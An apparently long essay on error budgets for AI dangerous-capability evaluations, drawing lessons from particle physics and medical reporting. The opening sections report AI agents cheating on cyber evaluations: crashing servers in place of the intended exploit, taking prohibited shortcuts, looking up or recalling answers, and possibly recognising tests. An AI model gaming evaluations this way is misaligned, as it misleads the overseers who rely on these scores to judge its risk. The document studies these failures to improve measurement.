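Fixing a benchmark does not help if developers keep using the old version. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), CVE-Bench's version 2.0 included the corrections, but OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported a score of 90% on version 1.0. An uncertainty budget would have listed the flaw as a source of error. The score was not necessarily 32.5 points too high, because the size of the error depends on how often a model benefits from the flaw.

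Agents also find test flaws that the designers missed. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched its old test transcripts for cheating. In its internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded because the agent crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found prohibited shortcuts in between 7.8% and 14.1% of cyber test runs, depending on the model. These figures measure how often models took shortcuts, not how much their scores rose as a result.

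### Answers the model already knows

A model may look up an answer during a test or remember it from training. Hamin and Edelman found that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, succeeded because the agent found a solution online. Evaluators can see these lookups in a transcript and prevent most of them by blocking internet access.

Memorization is much harder to measure. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning*, a security company's report on coding agents, points out that a model may recall the published fix for a flaw without looking anything up. An evaluator can compare scores on old public tasks and new unpublished ones if the two sets are about equally difficult. OpenAI's two versions of ExploitBench, with 41 older flaws and 20 recent ones, allow such a comparison, but the sets are too small for a precise answer. For a model that scores around 50% on both, the standard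 error of the difference would be about 14 points, so the comparison could easily miss a 20-point contamination effect.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and the International Network describes measuring unspoken recognition as an open line of research.

### From a test score to real harm

The last of these errors is the gap between doing well on a test and causing harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants tried to complete laboratory tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) without it.

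A trial on computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), produced very different results. AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the virology troubleshooting questions that OpenAI and Anthropic also use, novices averaged 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it.

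The trials used different people and tasks, so the difference between their results cannot be attributed to the gap alone. The laboratory result is also imprecise. Completion with AI was 0.79 times as likely as without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI more than doubling the completion rate. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but completion rates were low, which left the trial with little statistical power. Participants with AI still tended to get further through the steps. The trial used models from mid-2025.

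Even a much larger trial would still differ from a real attack. Ho and Berg note that laboratory studies could overstate the danger because they supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it because real attackers may have more time and motivation.

### A worked budget

The error budget below is for the model that solved 120 of 400 hacking tasks. Every number except the sampling error is invented for illustration. The quantity being measured is the model's success rate on similar tasks with a computing budget that a serious attacker could afford, which is larger than the test's.

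| Source of error | Assumed basis | Correction, in points | Standard uncertainty, in points | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 400 independent tasks, one attempt each | 0 | 2.3 | 23% |
| Elicitation | A larger budget would add 0 to 12 points | +6 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Grading | Experts regraded a sample and found the grader slightly lenient | −1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| Faulty tasks | An audit suggests an error of up to 3 points either way | 0 | 1.7 | 13% |
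| Contamination | Known answers added 0 to 4 points | −2 | 1.2 | 6% |
| Test recognition | No defensible number | Not quantified | Not quantified | |
| Gap between test and harm | No defensible number | Not quantified | Not quantified | |
| Total of quantified lines | | +3 | 4.8 | 100% |

The calculation treats every value between the assumed limits as equally likely, as in the weighing example. The corrected score is 33%, with a 95% interval of ± 9.4 points, or about 24% to 42%.

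That interval extends about 6 points below the published score of 30% and 12 above it, because a larger computing budget can reveal ability that the test missed but is unlikely to remove ability that the model has shown. An evaluator who reported 30 ± 9.4 points would put the upper end at 39% and wrongly conclude that the model was below the 40% threshold.

With unlimited tasks, the sampling line would disappear, but the upper end would fall only from 42% to 41%. Rerunning the test with the larger computing budget would lower it more, to just under 40%, if the rerun confirmed a gain of 6 points and left an uncertainty of 1 point. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, one attempt at each of 400 tasks would cost around $4,000.

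The errors may not be fully independent, because longer runs give a model more chances both to find a shortcut and to solve the task properly.

A test that is too easy can also produce large upper error bars. AISI reports large upper error bars on the time horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which solved nearly all of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks. Evaluators need harder tasks to narrow these error bars.

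### Where expert judgment can supply a number

Metrologists accept Type B evaluations, which rest on informed judgment, but that judgment must be based on evidence. An evaluator who has run several earlier models at small and large computing budgets can set reasonable limits for the next one. Those limits may still be too low, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reach higher performance at large budgets. Experts can also estimate how many grades are wrong by regrading a sample, and how many tasks are faulty by trying to solve them.

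Judgment is much less reliable for predicting real-world results from test results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. Virologists predicted 40%, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. It comes from only 77 trial participants, but its Wilson interval of 2% to 13% is below all three forecasts.

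The same people estimated the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. An average of such answers would fill the last line of the budget but would mislead readers about how much anyone knows.

### The danger of false precision

One objection to a budget with blank lines is that the interval should not be reported at all. If the test does not measure what matters, a narrow interval around its score gives false assurance, and a careful-looking calculation makes this worse. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test that Zhu and colleagues audited, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time because some requests were impossible and the correct response was to change nothing. That agent would get the same score on every run, so an interval based on repeated runs would have zero width.

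In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) argues that errors compound as a test moves from writing the tasks to simulating users to grading. If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, only 42% remains. Caban presents this as a rough guide, not a theorem, and could not quantify the grading stage for any of the five benchmark setups examined. Caban also warns that graders can agree perfectly about a distorted result, so high agreement does not make a test valid.

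The objection is correct about the blank lines, and a developer could easily misuse a budget by quoting the interval of 24% to 42% without the table. But omitting the interval would not make the test more valid. A score of 30% reported without an interval has all the same problems, and it hides the ones that evaluators can measure.

Publishing each line separately lets readers replace any range they disagree with and recalculate the interval. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points. A reader who therefore thinks the elicitation range of 0 to 12 points is too narrow can use 0 to 25 instead, and the interval in the example becomes 24% to 55%.

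Developers can also report results under different conditions. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets, and the Princeton researchers recommend varying the wording of prompts, the format of data and the reliability of the tools. If a model stays below the threshold under all these conditions, that supports the rule-out more strongly than any single interval could. If it crosses the threshold under one of them, readers need to know which one.

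A developer has to describe the remaining lines in words. The laboratory trial is a good model. Hong and colleagues published intervals for their main results, then wrote that they had excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. They also cautioned against using their findings to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models. A system card could likewise state which errors the developer has not quantified, whether each would probably make the model look safer or more dangerous, and what evidence would make an estimate possible.

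## How particle physics enforces its standards without a regulator

Particle physicists also face errors that more data cannot reduce, and no outside authority checks whether they have accounted for them. Instead, large teams review their own members' work, rival teams repeat it, and a separate group of physicists combines the published results.

The field's best-known standard is five sigma, or five standard deviations, the level of evidence physicists expect before anyone claims a discovery. Physicists calculate a p-value under the null hypothesis, usually that the data contain only known physics, and convert it into the number of standard deviations that cuts off the same area in the upper tail of a normal distribution. Five sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, which Lyons (2023), in *Five sigma revisited*, compares to the chance of guessing 22 coin tosses correctly.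 This p-value, like any other, is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

### From advice in 1968 to a convention in the 1990s

In the 1960s physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms. Many particles decay too quickly to leave a track, so physicists used the particles that came out of each collision to calculate the mass of a possible parent particle, and plotted the results. A new particle would produce a bump at its mass, but random fluctuations could also produce bumps.

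Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many chance bumps to expect. Physicists worldwide were measuring about 2 million collisions a year, which gave some 35 million possible masses. At 2,500 masses per histogram, that made roughly 15,000 histograms, each with at least ten places where a deceptive bump could appear. With over 100,000 chances for a fluke each year, physicists should expect several at four sigma and hundreds at three sigma. The number of published claims of exotic particles matched this estimate reasonably well.

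Rosenfeld's colleague Gerald Lynch had written a program called Game that hid a physicist's real histogram among 100 simulated ones containing no new particle. Colleagues who had to pick the most surprising histogram often chose a fake. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026), the first physicist to play picked two fakes and dismissed every other histogram, including his own.

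Early in the paper, Rosenfeld suggested that theorists wait for more than four sigma, and later for "nearly 5σ effects". He told experimenters to publish smaller bumps anyway and to treat them as a reason to repeat the experiment. This was advice rather than a rule, although the common account, as told in the magazine Symmetry, is that scientists developed the five-sigma rule after the test.

The five-sigma convention came much later. The physicist Tommaso Dorigo recalls on Science 2.0 that nobody applied a five-sigma criterion to the discovery of the W and Z bosons, which won the 1984 Nobel Prize. Franklin's *Shifting Standards* traces the change from no standard in the early 1960s to three sigma, then four, then five. Staley's *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics* reports Franklin's finding that five sigma began to take hold with the top quark in the mid-1990s. The CDF team at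 Fermilab first had a 2.8-sigma effect and deliberately called it "evidence". In 1995, with more data, CDF and its rival DZero each had a nearly five-sigma effect and announced an "observation". Over the next two decades, that distinction became standard in the two leading journals.

Journals now help to enforce the five-sigma standard. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, writes that they are very reluctant to allow the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion when a result falls below that level. Halpern's review of *Shifting Standards* (2014) describes five sigma as a measure by which papers claiming discovery have been accepted or rejected.

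In *Higgs and Significance*, Stenger recalls that *Physical Review Letters* asked Rosenfeld for a publication criterion because other teams could not reproduce many three-sigma results. Stenger calls this memory hazy and found no documents to support it. Rosenfeld's paper mentions no such request, and his advice to publish small bumps would be an odd response to one. The story is possible, but even if true it would not explain the five-sigma standard, because the criterion Stenger remembers was a chance below 1 in 10,000, or about 3.7 sigma.

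### The look-elsewhere effect

A three-sigma bump has a chance of 0.00135 of appearing at one place chosen in advance. The chance that at least one appears somewhere in 100 independent places is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. The table shows how quickly it weakens the lower thresholds. The last column uses roughly the number of chances Rosenfeld estimated for one year.

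| Threshold | Chance in one place | Chance somewhere in 100 places | Expected flukes in 100,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 2.3% | 90% | 2,275 |
| 3 sigma | 0.135% | 13% | 135 |
| 4 sigma | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 5 sigma | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.03 |

A local p-value is the chance of a fluctuation at least as significant as the observed bump in the place where the bump appeared. A global p-value is the chance of one at least that significant anywhere in the search, and the trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. When ATLAS, one of the two largest teams at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, found the Higgs boson in 2012, the bump had a local significance of 5.9 sigma. Accounting for the search across all masses from 110 to 600 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses) multiplied the p-value by about 100 and lowered the significance to 5.1 sigma.

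Neighboring masses are not independent, so physicists cannot simply count them. They can simulate many datasets without a new particle, run the whole search on each, and count how often any bump is as large as the real one. For a five-sigma bump, this would take about 10 million simulations. A shortcut by the physicists Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells needs only about 100. It counts how often the significance rises past a low level during the search and extrapolates to higher ones. In the simplest case,

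trial factor ≈ 1 + N√(π/2) × Z

where Z is the local significance and N is the effective number of separate regions in the search. In one example that Grosso and colleagues describe, N was 5.58. A three-sigma bump would then have a trial factor of 22 and a global p-value of 3%.

The same correction weakened the evidence in a famous false alarm from 2015, when ATLAS and the other large team, CMS, both saw more pairs of photons with a combined mass near 750 GeV than expected. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the local significances as 3.9 sigma for ATLAS and 3.4 for CMS. Allowing for everywhere the teams had searched reduced these to about 2.1 and 1.6 sigma, or chances of roughly 1 in 55 and 1 in 18 of seeing so large an excess without a new particle. The excess did not appear in the larger 2016 dataset.

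"Elsewhere" has no single correct definition. Lyons writes that a graduate student might count only one analysis, while the head of CERN, which runs the collider, might count every analysis of its data. In the Higgs papers, ATLAS and CMS each gave global results for a wide and a narrow range of masses, but Staley points out that CMS's wide range was narrower than ATLAS's narrow one. Grosso and colleagues accept that the choice takes judgment and ask physicists to state which definition they used.

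### Six sigma and a loose cable

In September 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team put the statistical error at 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic error at 7.4. The combined error, the square root of the sum of their squares, was 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was six sigma from the speed of light.

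Few physicists believed OPERA's result, and a loose fiber-optic cable turned out to have caused it. OPERA had included systematic errors in its calculation, but the actual error was about eight times as large as it had estimated. Measuring more neutrinos would have made the wrong result look more certain. With an unlimited number, the statistical error would have vanished and the result would have been 8.2 sigma.

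Like OPERA, the H1 team in Hamburg reported a high-sigma result that physicists later judged to be an error. In 2004 it announced a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks, at 6.2 sigma. A high sigma makes a statistical fluke very unlikely, but it is little evidence that the apparatus works or that the team has modeled the known physics correctly.

### How a result gets checked

Particle physicists usually report statistical and systematic errors separately, as OPERA did, although metrologists had moved away from that split. Readers can then see how much a longer run would help, and can question the systematic figure, which depends more on judgment. If systematic errors dominate and the team has underestimated them by half, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is 20,000 times larger. Lyons passes on a useful check from Bob Cousins of CMS, which is to calculate how much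 larger the systematic error would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, and then consider whether an error of that size is plausible.

Many teams also use blind analysis, which means choosing the calculations and the rules for selecting data before seeing how they affect the answer. They may hide the range of masses where a signal would appear, or add a secret number to the measurements until the method is final. In 1979, researchers measuring the electric charge of small levitated spheres claimed to have found free quarks. Luis Alvarez noticed that the raw results needed large corrections and suggested a blind analysis of future data, and the work produced no further papers. Lyons takes this as proof that blinding is valuable. The episode is at least suggestive, since large corrections give a team hoping for a discovery many chances to steer the result. Blinding would not,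 however, have revealed an equipment fault such as OPERA's loose cable.

The collaboration then reviews the analysis internally. ATLAS and CMS each have thousands of members, and normally all of them sign every paper. Members who did not do the analysis examine it, often before the team is allowed to look at the hidden data, and the rest of the collaboration can then comment on the draft. These reviewers can see the data and software, which journal referees usually cannot. They also have a reason to object to mistakes, because their own names will be on the paper.

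Internal review still misses errors. LHCb, another experiment at the collider, spent years reporting anomalies in the decays of certain particles. Its December 2022 result agreed much better with theory, and an overlooked source of background events seems to have distorted the original result.

The last check is a measurement by a rival experiment. In 2022 CDF published a W boson mass that differed from the theoretical prediction by seven sigma. ATLAS then got a value that disagreed with CDF's, and in 2024 CMS got one that agreed with the prediction. The discrepancy is still unexplained, but physicists can compare CDF's result with the other two instead of relying on its error bar alone.

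Dorigo argued on Science 2.0 that physicists should have accepted the Higgs boson in December 2011, when ATLAS and CMS each had about three sigma at the same mass. He reasoned that once one experiment has picked out a mass, the second needs no trial factor, the correction for searching many masses. He was right about the Higgs, but the 750 GeV excess two years after he wrote also appeared in both experiments at about the same mass, each time above three sigma, and it was a fluke. Agreement between two rival experiments is strong evidence, but less decisive than he thought.

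### The group that averages the results

The Particle Data Group, an international team, maintains the standard tables of particle properties. It grew out of compilations that Rosenfeld and others began in the 1950s. Its editors decide which measurements to use. By 1970, their stated reasons for excluding a measurement included the lack of a reported uncertainty.

The calculation itself requires an error. For measurements xᵢ with standard errors δᵢ, the group gives each one a weight of 1/δᵢ²:

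average = Σ(xᵢ/δᵢ²) / Σ(1/δᵢ²), with standard error 1/√Σ(1/δᵢ²)

It then checks whether the N measurements disagree more than their errors allow:

S = √(χ²/(N − 1)), where χ² = Σ(xᵢ − average)²/δᵢ²

If the stated errors are right, χ² should be close to N − 1 and S close to 1. If S is larger than 1, the group usually multiplies the error of the average by S, which it calls the scale factor. If the disagreement is very large, the group may refuse to average the results.

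Suppose three experiments measure a mass as 100, 102 and 104 units, each with a standard error of 1. The average is 102, with a standard error of 0.58. But χ² is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so S = √(8/2) = 2, and the group would publish an error of 1.15. A systematic error that nobody has identified still widens the published interval, unless it affects every experiment in the same way, as it would if all three used the same faulty reference.

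Another weakness of the method is that a team that understates its error gets more weight in the average. When later results disagree, the combined error grows for everyone. But the disagreement is public, and the editors can investigate the outlier.

### Publishing a search that found nothing

Most searches for new particles fail, and physicists publish them anyway. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) points out that leading journals print many papers titled "Search for..." that report no significant evidence. Such a paper gives an upper limit, usually at 95% confidence, on how strong an undetected signal could be. Earlier experiments at CERN, for example, excluded a Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence.

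Suppose a counting experiment records no events when known physics should produce 3.5 on average. If the true average were 3.0, the chance of recording none would be e⁻³, or 5%, so the upper limit on the average is 3.0 at 95% confidence. Subtracting the 3.5 events expected from known physics gives an upper limit of −0.5 on any new signal. Because a signal can't be negative, this would exclude every possible signal, including ones far too weak for the experiment to detect.

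Physicists avoid this with a method called CLs. They divide the chance of the result with a signal by its chance without one. For zero events and a signal of s, this is

e^−(s + 3.5) / e^−3.5 = e^−s

and setting it to 5% gives a limit of 3.0 signal events. A lucky shortage of background events no longer rules out signals that the experiment could not have seen.

Papers also report the expected limit, which is the median limit the experiment would set if there were no signal. In this example, a typical run would record three events and give a limit of about 5.2. Comparing the observed limit of 3.0 with the expected 5.2 shows readers that the team was somewhat lucky and that a repeat would probably give a weaker limit.

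Exclusion needs no look-elsewhere correction when a particle can have only one mass. A team may test hundreds of masses, but only a test at the true mass can wrongly exclude the particle. Grosso and colleagues cite Richard Lockhart's proof that, in general, the correction is at most k, the number of tested hypotheses that could be true at once.

Physicists require five sigma for a discovery but only 95% confidence for an exclusion because a false discovery sends a whole field in the wrong direction, while somebody will probably find a wrongly excluded particle later.

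### Should every search need five sigma?

In *Extraordinary claims*, Dorigo (2015) calls five sigma "an ad-hoc recipe with no solid foundations". His best example is the production of single top quarks, which theory had predicted. Physicists knew the quark's mass, so there was only one place to look, and almost nobody doubted the result. They still spent years reaching five sigma when three should have been enough.

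Lyons proposed different thresholds for different searches, based on how surprising the claim would be, how many places the team searched and how large the systematic errors were. The suggestions ranged from three sigma for single top quarks to more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos, with five for the Higgs boson and seven for a family of speculative particles. Lyons meant the numbers to start a discussion, not to serve as fixed rules.

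A fixed threshold can also favor the wrong hypothesis when there is a lot of data. In an example from the same paper, known physics predicts 1 event and a new theory predicts 10. A team observes 10 events, which is 5.2 sigma from known physics and exactly what the new theory predicts. The team then collects ten times as much data, which raises the predictions to 10 and 100, and observes 31 events. That is still 5.3 sigma from known physics, but it is so far below 100 that the data favor known physics over the new theory by a factor of more than 100 million. Both may be wrong, which the sigma alone cannot show.

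*Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) says physicists should start to believe an effect is real at closer to three sigma, once the look-elsewhere effect is included. The remaining doubt is whether the effect is new physics or an uncontrolled systematic error. Physicists now apply the five-sigma threshold for discoveries to the local significance. Grosso and colleagues would keep the threshold but apply it to the global significance.

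Defenders of the rule answer that a crude shared threshold is better than one that each team negotiates for itself. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) stresses that competing collaborations fix the same threshold in advance. It also notes that five sigma effectively eliminates chance as a plausible explanation, so physicists can concentrate on systematic errors. Joe Incandela, who led CMS during the Higgs discovery, told Staley that a result can easily lose a sigma as data arrive, and that one that drops from five to four is still solid.

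Both sides have a point, partly because the five-sigma rule does less than its reputation suggests, mainly controlling when physicists use the word "discovery". They still publish three-sigma results with their p-values, and Cousins thinks experienced physicists informally weigh prior belief and the consequences of error, whatever the threshold. A fixed threshold works well as a limit on claims if readers can still see each result's significance.

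### What AI evaluators could copy

Physicists usually hope to find something, so they set a demanding standard for discoveries. AI developers have the opposite incentive when they test for dangerous capabilities, so a strict standard for AI would apply to claims that a model lacks a capability. Physicists use 95% confidence for exclusions, but a false exclusion in their field does little harm, and that level may not be strict enough for testing whether a model can help build weapons. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is 14% at 95% confidence and 21% at 99%. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes 59 straight failures at 95% confidence and 90 at 99%.

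The format physicists use to report a failed search would suit a system card well. A developer would state the danger threshold, the upper bound it expected for a model without the capability, and the upper bound it observed. It could also include Cousins's check. If a model scores 30% and the danger threshold is 40%, the verdict would change only if weak elicitation had lowered the score by at least ten percentage points. Readers could compare that gap with how much extra computing has raised scores on similar tests.

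Developers also run many tests per model. If two equally capable models take 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a difference significant at the 5% level. Developers who highlight the largest improvement in a model card should therefore report how many comparisons they made.

Lockhart's rule is less reassuring for AI rule-outs than for those in physics. A particle has one mass, but a model can be dangerous in biology, hacking and AI research at the same time. If a model were just over the threshold in all three, and each independent test had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one false rule-out would be 14%. Within one area, the chance depends on how the developer combines its tests. It would be 19% if any one of four such tests could clear the model, but less than 1 in 100,000 if all four had to. In practice, the second figure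 could be higher, because weak elicitation could lower all four scores together.

Blind analysis is probably the easiest practice to adopt. Before the final runs, a developer can set the tasks, the number of attempts, the threshold, the treatment of refusals and the reasons for discarding a run. The treatment of refusals alone determined whether GPT-6 Astra crossed the threshold on its laboratory knowledge test. Human graders can also score answers without knowing which model wrote them, so that they don't expect more from a newer model.

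The practice of having rival teams measure the same quantity is much harder to copy in AI. ATLAS and CMS each have their own detector and software and years of data from the same collider, and they agree on what a particle's mass means. Outside evaluators of AI, including METR and AISI, usually run different tests from the developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran ExploitBench, but they counted success differently. The two companies tested each other's public models in 2025, mostly for misaligned behavior, but each used its own tests.

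CMS can refute an ATLAS result without ATLAS's permission. A comparable rival in AI evaluation would need to run the same tasks under the same definition of success, with its own elicitation and grading. It would also need full access to the model, meaning a version without safeguards, enough computing time, and permission to fine-tune it and to publish unwelcome results. An outside team can run a public benchmark on a released model without permission, but it cannot remove the safeguards from a closed model, and testing a model that refuses to answer gives little evidence of what it can do.

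## How medical journals made confidence intervals routine

For decades, medical researchers whose trials gave a p-value above 0.05 usually published that value and concluded that the treatment did not work, even though many of the trials were too small to support that conclusion. Physicists who search for a particle and find nothing instead publish an upper limit on the signal they could have missed.

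### Trials that found nothing

Doctors call a trial "negative" if it finds no statistically significant difference between the treated patients and the control group. In *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978) checked whether 71 negative trials from 20 journals had enrolled enough patients to have more than a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement. They found that 67 had too few patients to detect a 25% improvement that reliably, and 50 had too few to detect a 50% improvement, which would be a major advance for most diseases.

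They also calculated a 90% confidence interval for each result. In 57 trials the interval included a 25% improvement, and in 34 it included a 50% improvement. They concluded that many of the treatments "have not received a fair test".

Suppose a trial has 50 patients in each group, and 15 die in the control group (30%) and 12 in the treated group (24%). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of

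√(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50) ≈ 0.089

or about 9 points. The p-value is about 0.5, so the trial is negative. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 11 points worse to 23 points better. Halving the death rate would be a difference of 15 points, well inside that interval, and so would raising it by a third.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. To have 80% power to detect a fall in the death rate from 30% to 15%, a trial would need about 120 patients per group. To detect a fall of a quarter, to 22.5%, it would need about 540.

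Small trials could delay useful treatments. According to *The fossilization of randomized clinical trials*, most early trials of anticoagulants after heart attacks found 25% to 30% fewer deaths, but the investigators declared the results null because they were not statistically significant. Thomas Chalmers, one of Freiman's co-authors, reanalyzed the data and revived interest in the drugs, and larger trials then showed that the drugs worked.

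A finding that a model has no dangerous capability can fail in the same way. In the 2025 laboratory trial of novices working with AI, the difference between the groups was not significant, but the confidence interval included the possibility that AI more than doubled the completion rate. Comparisons between models have the same problem. If an older model's true success rate is 20% and a newer one's is 40%, and each attempts its own set of 20 tasks, a test at the usual 5% level will detect the difference less than three times in ten. In the remaining cases, the developer could truthfully report that it found no significant increase.

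Most medical investigators hoped to find a benefit, so they had a reason to run a bigger trial next time. AI developers usually hope to find nothing in their safety evaluations, so they don't have that reason to run bigger ones.

By 1994, researchers had cited Freiman's survey more than 700 times, but it had not made trials much bigger. In *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994) checked the trials that three leading journals published in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990. Of the 70 negative trials they could assess, only 16% had 80% power to detect a 25% difference, and 36% had 80% power to detect a 50% difference. These percentages did not improve consistently over the 15 years.

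Reporting improved more than the trials themselves did. None of the negative trials from 1975 included a sample size calculation, while 43% of those from 1990 did. But only 30% of the published calculations had enough detail for Moher and colleagues to replicate them.

### How the editors organized

Significance tests were themselves fairly new to medicine. Antibiotics and steroids reached the market around the 1950s, and reformers wanted a way to judge them that was quicker than relying on individual physicians and less open to pressure from drug companies. *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* (Fidler, 2006) reports a survey of three leading medical journals in which 18% of articles used significance tests in 1950 and 51% did in 1970.

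Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, argued for confidence intervals in a 1978 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published Freiman's survey that September. In 1986, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) published Gardner and Altman's *Confidence intervals rather than P values*, which argued that medical investigators usually want to know how large a difference is, not just whether it is significant. In the same issue, the BMJ told authors that it now expected confidence intervals where appropriate.

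Gardner and Altman later gave an example of what an interval adds. In two groups of 80 patients, the improvement rate was 20 percentage points higher on one treatment than on the other, with a 95% interval from 6 to 34 points. The p-value would be about 0.005, which sounds decisive, but a doctor might choose differently for a gain of 6 points than for one of 34.

Other journals soon followed. By 1988 they included the *Lancet*, the *Medical Journal of Australia*, the *American Journal of Public Health* and the *British Heart Journal* (Altman, Machin and colleagues, *Statistics with Confidence*, 2000). That year the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added confidence intervals to its Uniform Requirements, a common set of instructions for authors. The committee told authors to present findings with "appropriate indicators of measurement error or uncertainty (such as confidence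 intervals)" and not to rely solely on hypothesis tests. More than 500 journals eventually agreed to use the Uniform Requirements. Altman thought the passage was too brief and "rather nebulous", but authors who disliked the BMJ's policy now had fewer other journals to submit to.

Authors also needed help with the calculations, because most statistics textbooks did not cover them. Gardner and Altman collected the BMJ's explanatory articles into a book in 1989, and Gardner, his son Stephen and Paul Winter wrote a computer program to go with it.

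In 1996 a group of trial researchers, statisticians and editors published CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomized trial should include. They have revised it three times, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the current 30 items. Item 26 requires authors to report each group's result for every primary and secondary outcome, along with "the estimated effect size and its precision (such as 95% confidence interval)". Authors must also report the number of participants in each analysis and explain how they chose the sample size, including all the assumptions behind it. STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, cites CONSORT as an example to follow.

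For yes-or-no outcomes, item 26 asks for both absolute and relative effects, because a relative effect alone can mislead. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* (Stang and Rothman, 2023) describes a trial in which the outcome occurred in 95% of one group and 68% of the other. The investigators reported an odds ratio of 9.3, but the outcome was only 1.4 times as likely in the first group as in the second. Human uplift studies of AI models need to report both absolute and relative effects for the same reason.

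Some journals now also have rules for papers that test many outcomes. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, quotes the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s 2019 rules in *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting*. The rules require confidence intervals alongside significance tests. If a trial's plan did not specify a correction for multiple comparisons, its secondary results may have intervals but no p-values, and authors must warn readers that the intervals are unadjusted. Mayo objects that such intervals no longer have their stated coverage. She is right if readers pick out the most striking result, as they may in a system card that reports dozens of tests.

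### What the rules changed

Rothman got the chance to enforce his views in the mid-1980s as an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health*. In letters requesting revisions, he told authors to remove all references to hypothesis tests and statistical significance.

*Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think* (Fidler, Thomason and colleagues, 2004) examined 594 of the journal's articles from 1982 to 2000. The share that relied solely on p-values fell from 63% to 5%, and the share that reported intervals rose from 10% to 54%. Most of the change happened within about two years of Rothman's arrival. At *Epidemiology*, a journal he later edited, more than 90% of articles in 2000 reported intervals and none contained a p-value.

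But very few authors mentioned their intervals when they discussed their results. An author could publish an interval that included both serious harm and large benefit and still write that the treatment had no effect, though readers could now see from the interval that the data didn't support that conclusion.

Later surveys found large increases elsewhere, though from different starting points. Altman and colleagues give figures for two journals. Stang and Rothman used software to search 385,867 abstracts of randomized trials. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of major HIV and AIDS journals* covers ten journals in one specialty.

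| Publications | Earlier share with intervals | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| *British Medical Journal*, papers using statistics | 4% (1977) | 62% (1994) |
| *American Journal of Epidemiology* | About 35% (1980) | 70% (1990) |
| HIV and AIDS journals, abstracts | 11% (1988) | 56% (2022) |
| Randomized trials, abstracts using statistics | 0.5% (1975) | 29% (2021) |

Editors' rules only partly explain why confidence intervals became routine. The *American Journal of Epidemiology* had no rule requiring them, and epidemiologists were probably learning to use them anyway. In fields without that habit, reporting changed very little. Of 370 papers in the *American Journal of Physiology* in 1996, one reported a confidence interval. In 1993, the rate was 16% in two radiology journals, compared with 52% in the BMJ.

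Requiring confidence intervals did not ensure that papers reported them. Eight years after the BMJ changed its policy, more than a third of its papers that used statistics still had none. In 1993 Altman read the instructions of 135 leading journals and found that only 19 mentioned confidence intervals explicitly. *Diabetic Medicine* asked for intervals that year, but by 1999 its guidelines no longer mentioned them and only referred authors to the Uniform Requirements.

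Abstracts have improved least, although they are the part most people read. Since 1990, trial abstracts have most commonly reported a p-value without a confidence interval. Anthropic's system card has a similar gap in uncertainty reporting between its body and its summary.

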